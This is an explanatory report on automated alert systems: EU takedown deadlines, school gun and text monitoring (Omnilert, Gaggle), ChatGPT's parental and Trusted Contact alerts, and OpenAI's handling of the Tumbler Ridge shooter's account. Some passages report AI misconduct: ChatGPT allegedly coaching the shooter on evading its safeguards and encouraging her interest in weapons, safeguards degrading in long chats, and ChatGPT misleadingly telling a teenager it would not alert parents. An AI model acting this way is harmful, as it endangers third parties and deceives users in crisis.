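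The rule would have made little difference to the original Christchurch video, which Facebook says it removed within minutes of hearing from police. It would also have worked poorly against the copies, because an order identifies content by its exact web address, and the authorities would have had to find and list the 300,000 copies that got past Facebook's filters. Fingerprints and soundtrack matching work better for finding copies, although a strict deadline may encourage companies to build such tools.

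Critics argue that short deadlines lead companies to remove too much. A company that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while a wrong removal usually costs it much less, so the safest response to a doubtful order is to obey. The regulation exempts material published for journalism, education, research or art, but working out whether a video of an attack is propaganda or evidence collected by an activist may take longer than an hour. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar national rule in June 2020, partly because an hour left no time to get a court ruling before removing the content.

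The EU rule partly addresses this by providing for review after the removal. The company must keep the content for six months so that it can be restored, and both the company and the author can challenge the order in court. If the order came from another country, the authority where the company is based can examine it within 72 hours. Because these safeguards apply only after the removal, they help the author of a documentary more than someone who posts footage of a protest that will be over by evening.

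Over-removal is probably a greater danger outside the orders. A company that wants to avoid orders may set its own filters to remove anything doubtful, and no authority will have reviewed those posts. A small hosting service that receives an order may have nobody available at 3 am who can judge it, and will then either miss the deadline or take the post down without reading it.

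## School monitoring: false alarms and a cancelled alert that still brought police

A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a false alert about a student can bring armed police to a school before anyone corrects it. Many American schools use software to look for guns in camera footage or for signs of suicide and violence in what students write.

### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student and three friends were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating crisps after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for visible guns, and it flagged something in the student's hand. Reviewers at the company, also called Omnilert, looked at the flag and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public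 Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

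According to the students' account in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon. One officer thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

The principal didn't know that the safety officials had cancelled the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily overlook the separate text message announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety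 staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as designed. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. The inspector general attributed the flag mainly to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. The investigators found no racial bias, because the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race. It could still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and checking that would require error rates for each group. The student's grandfather also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the finding doesn't address.

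The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and training staff and police twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. It had claimed to have trained them before the launch, but investigators couldn't confirm that because nobody supplied attendance records.

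A year later, the district still stood by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the school district, the county and several officials (Eberhart, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, 2026). They want damages and a court order that stops the use of Omnilert until there are adequate checks and training.

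### How much a false alert costs

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 initial flags, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need police. The students' lawyers describe this as a false positive rate above 99%, but Matthews points out that some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

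According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90% in the Kenwood case. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a real gun. That is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's figures, unless most alerts have much lower scores. A reviewer who sees a 90% score should probably give it little weight.

Still, a false alert that trained staff cancel within two minutes does almost no harm. A district may reasonably accept many of them, because a missed gun can be far worse. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit against Omnilert that its software failed to detect the gun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The Kenwood alert was dangerous because one person could keep acting on it after others had dismissed it.

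### What a reliable cancellation needs

WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that, according to the district's head of school safety, Omnilert alerts would go to administrators, school police officers and the police department because "seconds matter". Alerting everybody at once is faster than passing a message along a chain, but it makes an alert harder to withdraw. Suppose each of the 12 recipients who didn't take part in the review independently notices a cancellation 95% of the time. The chance that all 12 notice it is 0.95¹², or 54%, so 46% of cancellations would leave at least one person believing that the alert is still active.

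The lawsuit accuses school officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district did have a protocol, under which its safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police and principals received alerts only "for awareness". But a principal who sees what looks like an armed student is unlikely to treat the alert as background information.

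When an alert is cancelled, the system should update the original alert as well as send a new message. If the link had opened a video with "cancelled" across the picture, the principal would have seen the word while enlarging the hand. But a copy doesn't update, and according to the lawsuit, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot. Each image should therefore show the time of the alert and an instruction to check its status before calling anyone.

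The system could also ask every recipient to confirm the cancellation, so that safety staff can phone those who haven't. At Kenwood, staff would have had 11 minutes to do this before the principal called. But a confirmation, like a nurse's tap on "acknowledge", wouldn't prove that the recipient had read the message.

A cancellation doesn't reach people who hear about the alert by phone. The precinct received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and the officers on their way had not seen the cancellation, even though a police representative had helped to make it. The police therefore need a way to check an alert's status before they send officers, and again while the officers are driving.

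A simpler remedy would be to send each alert only to the safety staff at first. Other recipients would get it if the staff confirmed the threat, or automatically if nobody had decided after two minutes. In a real attack, this could delay warning people in the building by up to two minutes, when they might have been locking doors. The wait wouldn't delay the police under the district's protocol, which already requires safety staff to confirm a threat before calling them. The case for waiting is stronger in the evening, when few people are in the building.

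### Software that reads what students write

The company Gaggle makes software that scans what students write or search for on school laptops and accounts. It covers about 6 million students in 1,500 American school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how the company responds to what the software finds. When the software detects possible self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and if the danger seems imminent, it phones school officials. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student at home. Bryan and Lurye describe this as rare but give no number.

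*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online. Twelve advertised round-the-clock monitoring but only six advertised human review, so at least six appear to monitor students at night without their own staff checking the flags. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police.

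Bryan and Lurye's investigation, and a second one by Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, give figures for four districts that use Gaggle:

| District | Period | Alerts | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
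| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Not given | Alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the total |

The Lawrence figures imply that a little over a third of the alerts, or roughly 400, deserved attention. That is respectable for such a rare problem, but Gaggle's reviewers had already removed the flags they considered harmless. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. School officials decided which alerts were a "nonissue", and they may have dismissed some students who were in trouble.

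In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to an involuntary hospitalisation. This rate probably doesn't apply elsewhere. The district has over 100,000 students and had about one alert a year for every 800 of them, whereas in Vancouver one student in ten was the subject of an alert. The Polk figure comes from the school safety programme, which may have received only the most serious cases.

Lurye also describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who was chatting online with classmates in August 2023 when she made an offensive joke about killing people. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the software as intended and should have treated the joke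 as "a teachable moment".

The school may have had little choice, since a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law sets a very low escalation threshold and discourages staff from first finding out whether a student was joking. A short handoff gap is then a disadvantage, because the police arrive before anybody has read the rest of the chat.

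Some monitoring covers text that students never sent. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, discusses punishing students for email drafts written off campus. A draft is weaker evidence of a threat than a sent message, since the writer may have decided not to send it.

### Students reached in time, and the missing evidence

The schools argue mainly that the alerts reveal problems no adult knew about. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that she or a colleague often has to tell families about problems they were unaware of, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. In another district near Seattle, a student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages for the monitoring staff to find. Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

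These cases are good evidence that alerts sometimes lead to help. They don't show how many students would have got help anyway, or how many stopped writing about their problems because of the software. One student in Owasso no longer searched for anything personal on her school laptop, and the Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know about the flags. The alerts can also cause students new problems. At least six in Vancouver may have had their sexuality or gender identity revealed to school officials, and Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after similar concerns.

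There is almost no independent evidence that school monitoring is beneficial. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and no comprehensive research on whether such programmes prevent suicide. In 2025, O'Daffer and Bloss still reported little research on whether the programmes work. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, argues that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one extra counsellor.

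Researchers could test the software by introducing it in many districts in random order, much as Kaiser Permanente introduced its hospital alarm at one site after another. They would need to count emergency visits for self-harm as well as deaths, because most districts have too few suicides to reveal a change.

### Nights and holidays

A school open seven hours a day for 180 days a year has staff on duty for 1,260 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 14%. Gaggle scans students' accounts around the clock. Outside school hours, an urgent alert reaches somebody's private phone, a company's night staff or the police.

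The person who receives an alert also needs to be able to find the student. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described a Friday evening when the principal of Keene High School got an alert about a child at risk of suicide while the district's student records system was down. He rushed to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police. Linewize sells a similar product, and its *Considerations and best practices* tells schools that their contacts need access to students' addresses after hours, because Linewize staff will provide only a user name in an emergency.

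Fast access at night can conflict with privacy. Gaggle lets staff open its screenshots without a password for the first 72 hours, so that someone woken by an alert can read them quickly. The links used to stay open indefinitely, so reporters who had requested records from Vancouver could read almost 3,500 private student documents.

Linewize also requires at least one contact to be reachable whenever its monitoring is active. According to *Office numbers only in phone tree*, Linewize staff will call people outside their stated hours to avoid a gap in coverage. The rule is sensible, but people sleep through calls. If each of three contacts answers half the time at 2 am, one alert in eight reaches none of them. A school can list the police as a contact for such cases.

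Companies now also sell alert review outside school hours. Securly, another monitoring company, offers analysts who can review alerts at night, on weekends and on holidays. Gaggle (2026) announced an AfterHours service that handles alerts when schools are closed. The reviewers can read a message at 2 am but can't go to the student. For imminent threats after school hours, Gaggle notifies the local authorities, who decide whether to visit.

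The same message might therefore bring a counsellor at 2 pm and a police officer at 2 am, although the danger is no greater at night. Similarly, after the Kenwood alert, the school's officer called the precinct only because school was over. Police visits carry their own risks, as the dispute over crisis lines shows. At night a parent is often in the next room, so a counsellor on call could phone the parent first and involve the police if that failed or if the parent might be the danger. Several districts could share such a counsellor, because each has few urgent alerts on any one night.

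The software could also show the student a helpline number as soon as it flags a message about suicide. Facebook does this once a reviewer thinks someone is at risk. A student flagged by mistake would spend a few seconds reading the notice. The notice would remind students that the school is watching, and some would move to a private device. But if the school is closed until September, it may be the only response a student gets that night.

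## ChatGPT alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A school that gets an alert knows which student is in danger and has the parents' phone number. OpenAI usually doesn't know who could check on a ChatGPT user, so it asks users to name someone in advance. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to get alerts, and since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative.

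### From no referral to a named contact

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month, explained whom the company would tell about a dangerous conversation. Its reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. ChatGPT gave suicidal users a helpline number, but OpenAI did not alert anyone else.

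LAist pointed out that American psychotherapists don't all have to report self-harm either, but they must intervene if a client is at immediate risk. However, a therapist has met the client, while OpenAI would be sending police to a stranger's home based on a chat. It would face the same risks as crisis lines that send responders without consent.

*Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the next step, which was to alert parents. A parent can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, a text message and a push alert. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false because it thought silence was worse. Hembree reported in *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* that parents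 should expect an alert hours after the flag.

Hembree also wrote that OpenAI might contact the police if it couldn't reach the parents. OpenAI's own post said only that the company was still working out when and how to do this. OpenAI's later help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, tells parents to call the emergency services themselves if the danger may be immediate.

In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cover teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity, and in August it announced alerts about eating disorders. Parents never see the conversation. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, told Axios in *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* that the company wanted to protect teenagers' privacy but give parents enough information to act. Teenagers can unlink their account at any time. The parent is notified but gets no further alerts.

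### Trusted Contact step by step

Adults got a similar option with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). These are the steps, with the source of support that the user has at each one:

| Step | What happens | Who is with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings | No crisis yet, in the ideal case |
| Acceptance | The contact has a week to accept the invitation | As above |
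| Detection | Software looks for talk of suicide that suggests serious danger | The model |
| Notice | ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests words for getting in touch first | The model |
| Review | A trained reviewer assesses the situation, ideally within an hour | The model |
| Message | The contact gets a short email, text, WhatsApp or in-app message | The model |
| Check-in | The contact reads the message and reaches the user | The contact |

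Unless the user acts on the notice, they are alone with the model from the first alarming message until the contact gets in touch. The one-hour target covers only part of that time. If a review takes 50 minutes and the contact looks at their phone two hours later, the user has waited almost three hours even though OpenAI met its target.

The message tells the trusted contact only that suicide came up in a worrying way, and encourages them to check in. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat. A crisis line supervisor can read the whole conversation before deciding whether to send help, but a trusted contact has to decide what to do from a few sentences. However, the contact knows the person and may live nearby.

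There is also no second contact to try if the first is asleep. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts who can't reach the person to try another channel or ask someone else to check, and to call the emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. These steps depend on the contact having read the message. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is not an emergency service and users shouldn't rely on it alone.

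The week allowed for acceptance leaves another gap. If someone enrols during a crisis, their contact can't be alerted until they accept the invitation, which may take days. OpenAI recommends talking to the contact before sending it, which is good advice but hard to follow for someone who finds the subject difficult to raise.

The launch post described the trigger for an alert as talk of self-harm. The help page now refers to suicide instead, which could exclude people who hurt themselves without wanting to die.

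### What the model does during the wait

While the reviewers work, the user can keep chatting. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that tries to calm the situation, refuses to give harmful details and steers the user towards safer alternatives. It can also use "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things the user said in earlier chats. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. Without them, a user could mention a suicide plan on Monday, and the model could answer a related question on Tuesday without taking the plan into account.

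A user can have a long conversation with ChatGPT during an hour's wait. In August 2025, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a chat went on. It might recommend a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that the safe-response score in long chats about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. It didn't give the starting score, so it's unclear how often the model still fails.

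*ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, compared ChatGPT's replies to teenagers, using the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a new mode for them in August. The share of replies about suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The underlying model may also have changed, so the new mode may not be the cause.

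For a time, at least, ChatGPT could also switch the user to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that, whichever model the user had chosen, conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer but follows safety rules more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched one message at a time. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though The Decoder noted that a user who didn't ask might never notice the switch.

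Within weeks, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* quotes an announcement that they would now go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that OpenAI had updated to recognise distress. Speed matters because a long pause after a confession can feel like a rejection. By May 2026 the default model was the newer GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI's posts from that month describe its safeguards without mentioning a switch between models, so this routing may have ended.

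### How many people the reviewers can reach

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. That averages about 120 people a minute.

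OpenAI warned that its estimate might change significantly, because small differences in how it measures something so rare have a large effect. The number of users has also grown. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) assumed 900 million users and calculated 1.35 million people a week. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT at over a billion weekly users in September 2026, which would mean 1.5 million people if the share hasn't changed.

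A small team can't review all these cases. The 13 reviewers in the earlier example, who spend five minutes on each flag, could handle 2.6 people a minute, or about 2% of the 120. Reviewing everyone would require almost 600 reviewers at any moment, or about 2,500 employees working in shifts. Even that leaves no time for false flags, which would outnumber the true ones unless OpenAI sets a very high escalation threshold.

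Trusted Contact avoids most of this work because it can only send an alert for someone who has enrolled. If 1% of the 1.2 million had a confirmed contact, reviewers would get 12,000 cases a week, not counting false flags, which would keep six of them busy. If 20% had one, it would take about 120 reviewers. The one-hour target is much easier to meet while few people have enrolled. If the feature became popular, OpenAI would have to hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or let people wait longer.

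Outsiders can't tell how close the system is to that point. OpenAI has published its estimate of how many people are at risk and its target for review times, but not how long reviews actually take or how many reviewers it employs. It also hasn't published the number of alerts, the share that were false or how many people in danger the system missed. The 988 Lifeline's monthly answer times, by contrast, are public.

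Even careful reviewers will make some errors. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to sensitive messages for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating the replies rather than the danger to the user, but reviewers assessing an ambiguous chat probably disagree at least as often.

### How long parents waited in an independent test

The best outside evidence on timing comes from Common Sense Media, which tested parent alerts between July and September 2026. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

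Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. Before the August launch, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another arrived three days after. After the launch, two arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. None of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was minutes or days old. OpenAI sent no more alerts on those accounts, even though the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

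Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on a teenager's history with ChatGPT than on how alarming a message is. If so, a teenager who has only asked about homework would get little protection the first time they mention suicide.

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. Some test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many of each. If each eligible account had a 25% chance of triggering an alert, twelve eligible accounts would produce no alerts only 3% of the time, but six would produce none 18% of the time. The test therefore shows that alerts are unreliable on new accounts, but the theory about history is still a guess based on very few alerts.

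A shorter wait is possible, at least for smaller services. Common Sense Media found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. OpenAI would need far more staff to do the same for ChatGPT, but it could put a time on ChatGPT's alerts at almost no cost.

### A feature few users had heard of

An opt-in alert also depends on people knowing it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other ChatGPT users about Trusted Contact, and none had received a notice about it. Her colleague Megan Lim then signed up as a new user, and the app prompted her to pick a voice but didn't mention the feature.

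When Lim asked about Trusted Contact directly, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself once Chatterjee insisted. The conversation was in voice mode, which Trusted Contact doesn't cover, so the typed version might have given a better answer. OpenAI told NPR that it was working on extending the feature to voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

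If ChatGPT suggests adding a trusted contact during a crisis, that person may not accept in time to help. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer everyone the feature before any emergency. OpenAI could do this by adding one screen to the sign-up process.

Other clinicians disagreed about who would use it. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In her focus groups, people wanted a contact they could choose in advance, while they were thinking clearly. She found it simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. The chief executive of the American Psychological Association also praised the idea in OpenAI's launch post, but the association had helped OpenAI develop it.

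Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful. Many people who seriously consider suicide believe they are a burden, so a chatbot's suggestion may not persuade them to involve a friend. She also thought software couldn't replace a clinician's help in choosing the right person. Still, she saw the feature as one more chance to connect someone with human support.

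Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29 in February 2025, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. An alert to her parents or friend might have changed what happened. But people who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone they know are unlikely to nominate one of them as a contact, so Trusted Contact probably works best for people who have already told someone.

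### Telling the user before the review

Before any human looks at the conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that their contact may get an alert. Without this notice, there is no review and no message to the contact. The notice is mainly for consent, since a user who agreed to the arrangement months ago may have forgotten it. It may also be the fastest route to help. If the user immediately texts the contact one of the suggested opening messages, the contact can step in within minutes, without a reviewer.

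The notice can also do harm. Users can remove their contact at any time, and someone who feels ashamed may do so while the review is under way. Others may take back what they wrote, or stop confiding in ChatGPT and tell nobody else. A user determined to die might act sooner for fear that someone will intervene. No published evidence shows how often any of this happens.

False flags make the problem worse. Reviewers stop them before they reach the contact, but by then the user has seen the notice. A novelist whose draft triggers the software several times may well turn the feature off.

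Secret alerts would avoid some of these reactions, but only the first time. Once the contact got in touch, the user would find out why and have good reason to distrust both the chatbot and the friend. Deterring users also matters more when they can leave a service without anyone noticing. Telling users first therefore seems right for adults who chose the arrangement, but OpenAI should publish how many remove their contact or end the chat soon after the notice. If many do, it could try sending the notice after the review, a few minutes before it messages the contact, which would also spare users notices about most false flags.

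The case is harder with teenagers, because a parent may be the source of the danger and the teenager didn't choose who gets the alert. OpenAI's descriptions of parental alerts don't mention telling the teenager first. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a teenager it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were switched on. That may be literally true, since a reviewer decides whether to send an alert, but a teenager would take it as a promise of secrecy. If they then saw a parent receive an alert, they might never confide in ChatGPT again.

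### What other companies do

Meta's alerts to parents about chats with Meta AI also follow human review. Meta contacts the emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, a step OpenAI declined to take for self-harm in 2025. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the company trains its AI to connect teenagers with expert resources and support.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced in December 2025 that software would check chats for signs of suicide or self-harm and show the user a banner with helplines. The banner appears within seconds, but the user still has to contact a helpline. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The ban removes the risk of a bad reply to a teenager if the company gets the user's age right, but it also removes the chance to notice that a teenager is in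 distress.

All these measures depend on the software recognising the danger. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), testers used teenage accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's Gemini. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they still missed warning signs of conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders. Meta objected that the tests took place before it introduced important updates.

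Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a March 2026 workshop with companies and clinicians, found that most prominent AI companies already use measures such as hotline referrals and calming exercises. It lists the handoff to human care among the unsolved problems, especially for users who would rather keep talking to the AI than be referred.

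## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a flag that was reviewed and went no further

OpenAI's self-harm alerts go to a parent or friend, but when a ChatGPT user seems likely to attack someone else, the company's staff can contact the police. In June 2025 the company decided not to contact them about a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. She killed eight people on 10 February 2026.

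### What OpenAI confirms and what others allege

OpenAI confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

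Most of the claims about the internal debate come from people who are suing OpenAI. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* describes an early suit alleging that 12 employees reviewed the chats and saw a serious threat to others, that employees then recommended telling the police, and that company leaders refused. In September 2026, 30 people who were at the school during the attack filed new suits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that the refusal came from the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane.

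Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision, and said public relations played no role. Neither denial contradicts the claim that some employees wanted to call the police.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account, staff review it, and OpenAI bans it without telling the police | OpenAI confirms |
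| June 2025 | Staff recommend a police referral and leaders overrule them | Plaintiffs allege |
| After the ban | The user opens a second account | OpenAI confirms |
| After the ban | She continues to discuss violent scenarios with ChatGPT, including one like the later attack | Plaintiffs allege |
| Some months before the letter of 26 February 2026 | OpenAI loosens its criteria for police referrals | OpenAI confirms, without an exact date |
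| 10 February 2026 | She kills her mother and half-brother at home, five students and an education assistant at the school, and then herself | Authorities |
| After the shooting | OpenAI gives the police information on both accounts | OpenAI confirms |

A third kind of evidence is press reporting from unnamed sources. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards and encouraged her interest in weapons. If this is true, the chatbot made the danger worse while no responder knew about it.

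### Why the case fell below the threshold

In 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could report a user to the police if they found an imminent threat to other people, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI also required the threat to be credible, meaning that the person might really carry it out.

Imminence is an odd test for a planned attack, which can be months away. At Crisis Text Line, imminent risk means the texter intends to act within 24 to 48 hours. The Tumbler Ridge flag came in June, almost eight months before the shooting. Reviewers who found no imminent plan then may have been right, even if the danger was real.

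The condition makes sense for emergency dispatch, because police can't stand outside someone's house for months. But an early report gives them more time to make enquiries, talk to the family or bring in a mental health service. It would be more sensible to use the likelihood and severity of an attack to decide whether the police get a report, and its imminence to decide how fast they respond.

Reviewers also look for a target, a means and a time, but a chat may contain none of these. A user who already has a target doesn't need to discuss it with a chatbot, and one who is still undecided can't name a date. Others may present their plan as fiction or spread it across several accounts.

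Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people planning an attack mention a target to the chatbot, 50% mention a means and 30% mention a time. If these are independent, a reviewer who requires all three would detect only 9% of attackers. Requiring any two would raise that to 45%, but it would also wrongly include more novelists, because their plots usually have a victim and a weapon.

### The revised criteria

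O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's referral criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She added that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the stages:

1. Software scans chats and user behaviour for signs of violence.
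2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or send the case for closer review.
3. In a small share of cases, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

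The statement gives no time limit for any of these stages, whereas Trusted Contact has a one-hour target for review. The statement also keeps the word "imminent". If the June 2025 account would now qualify, either the staff interpret that word more loosely or the chats contained signs of a more immediate danger than OpenAI has described.

O'Leary said OpenAI loosened its criteria "several months ago", which must have been before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company didn't answer when asked for the exact date. If OpenAI had reviewed its earlier bans then, it could have referred this account to police before the shooting. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention such a review.

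In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI on Canada's behalf to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He said that chief executive Sam Altman had told him reassessments were already under way. A service should routinely reassess past flags whenever it lowers its escalation threshold, because it made the old decisions under a standard it has since rejected.

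O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the software's thresholds. Direct contacts would let OpenAI notify police faster, but speed wasn't the obstacle in this case, since the company had months to find out how to reach them.

### What the ban did and didn't do

A ban takes effect immediately and needs nobody outside the company. If ChatGPT was helping or encouraging the user, OpenAI was right to ban her, since it could hardly keep serving someone it had caught planning violence. But the ban affected only her access to ChatGPT, and she could carry on planning without it.

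The ban also meant that OpenAI could learn nothing more from the account. A later message that named a date would have been strong evidence for a referral, but the user could now send one only from a new account. OpenAI's system for recognising returning users didn't connect the two accounts, so its reviewers didn't know she had returned.

Nobody who could act on the danger learned of the ban, but the user knew that something she had written had crossed a line. That knowledge might frighten some people into stopping and teach others to be more careful about what they write.

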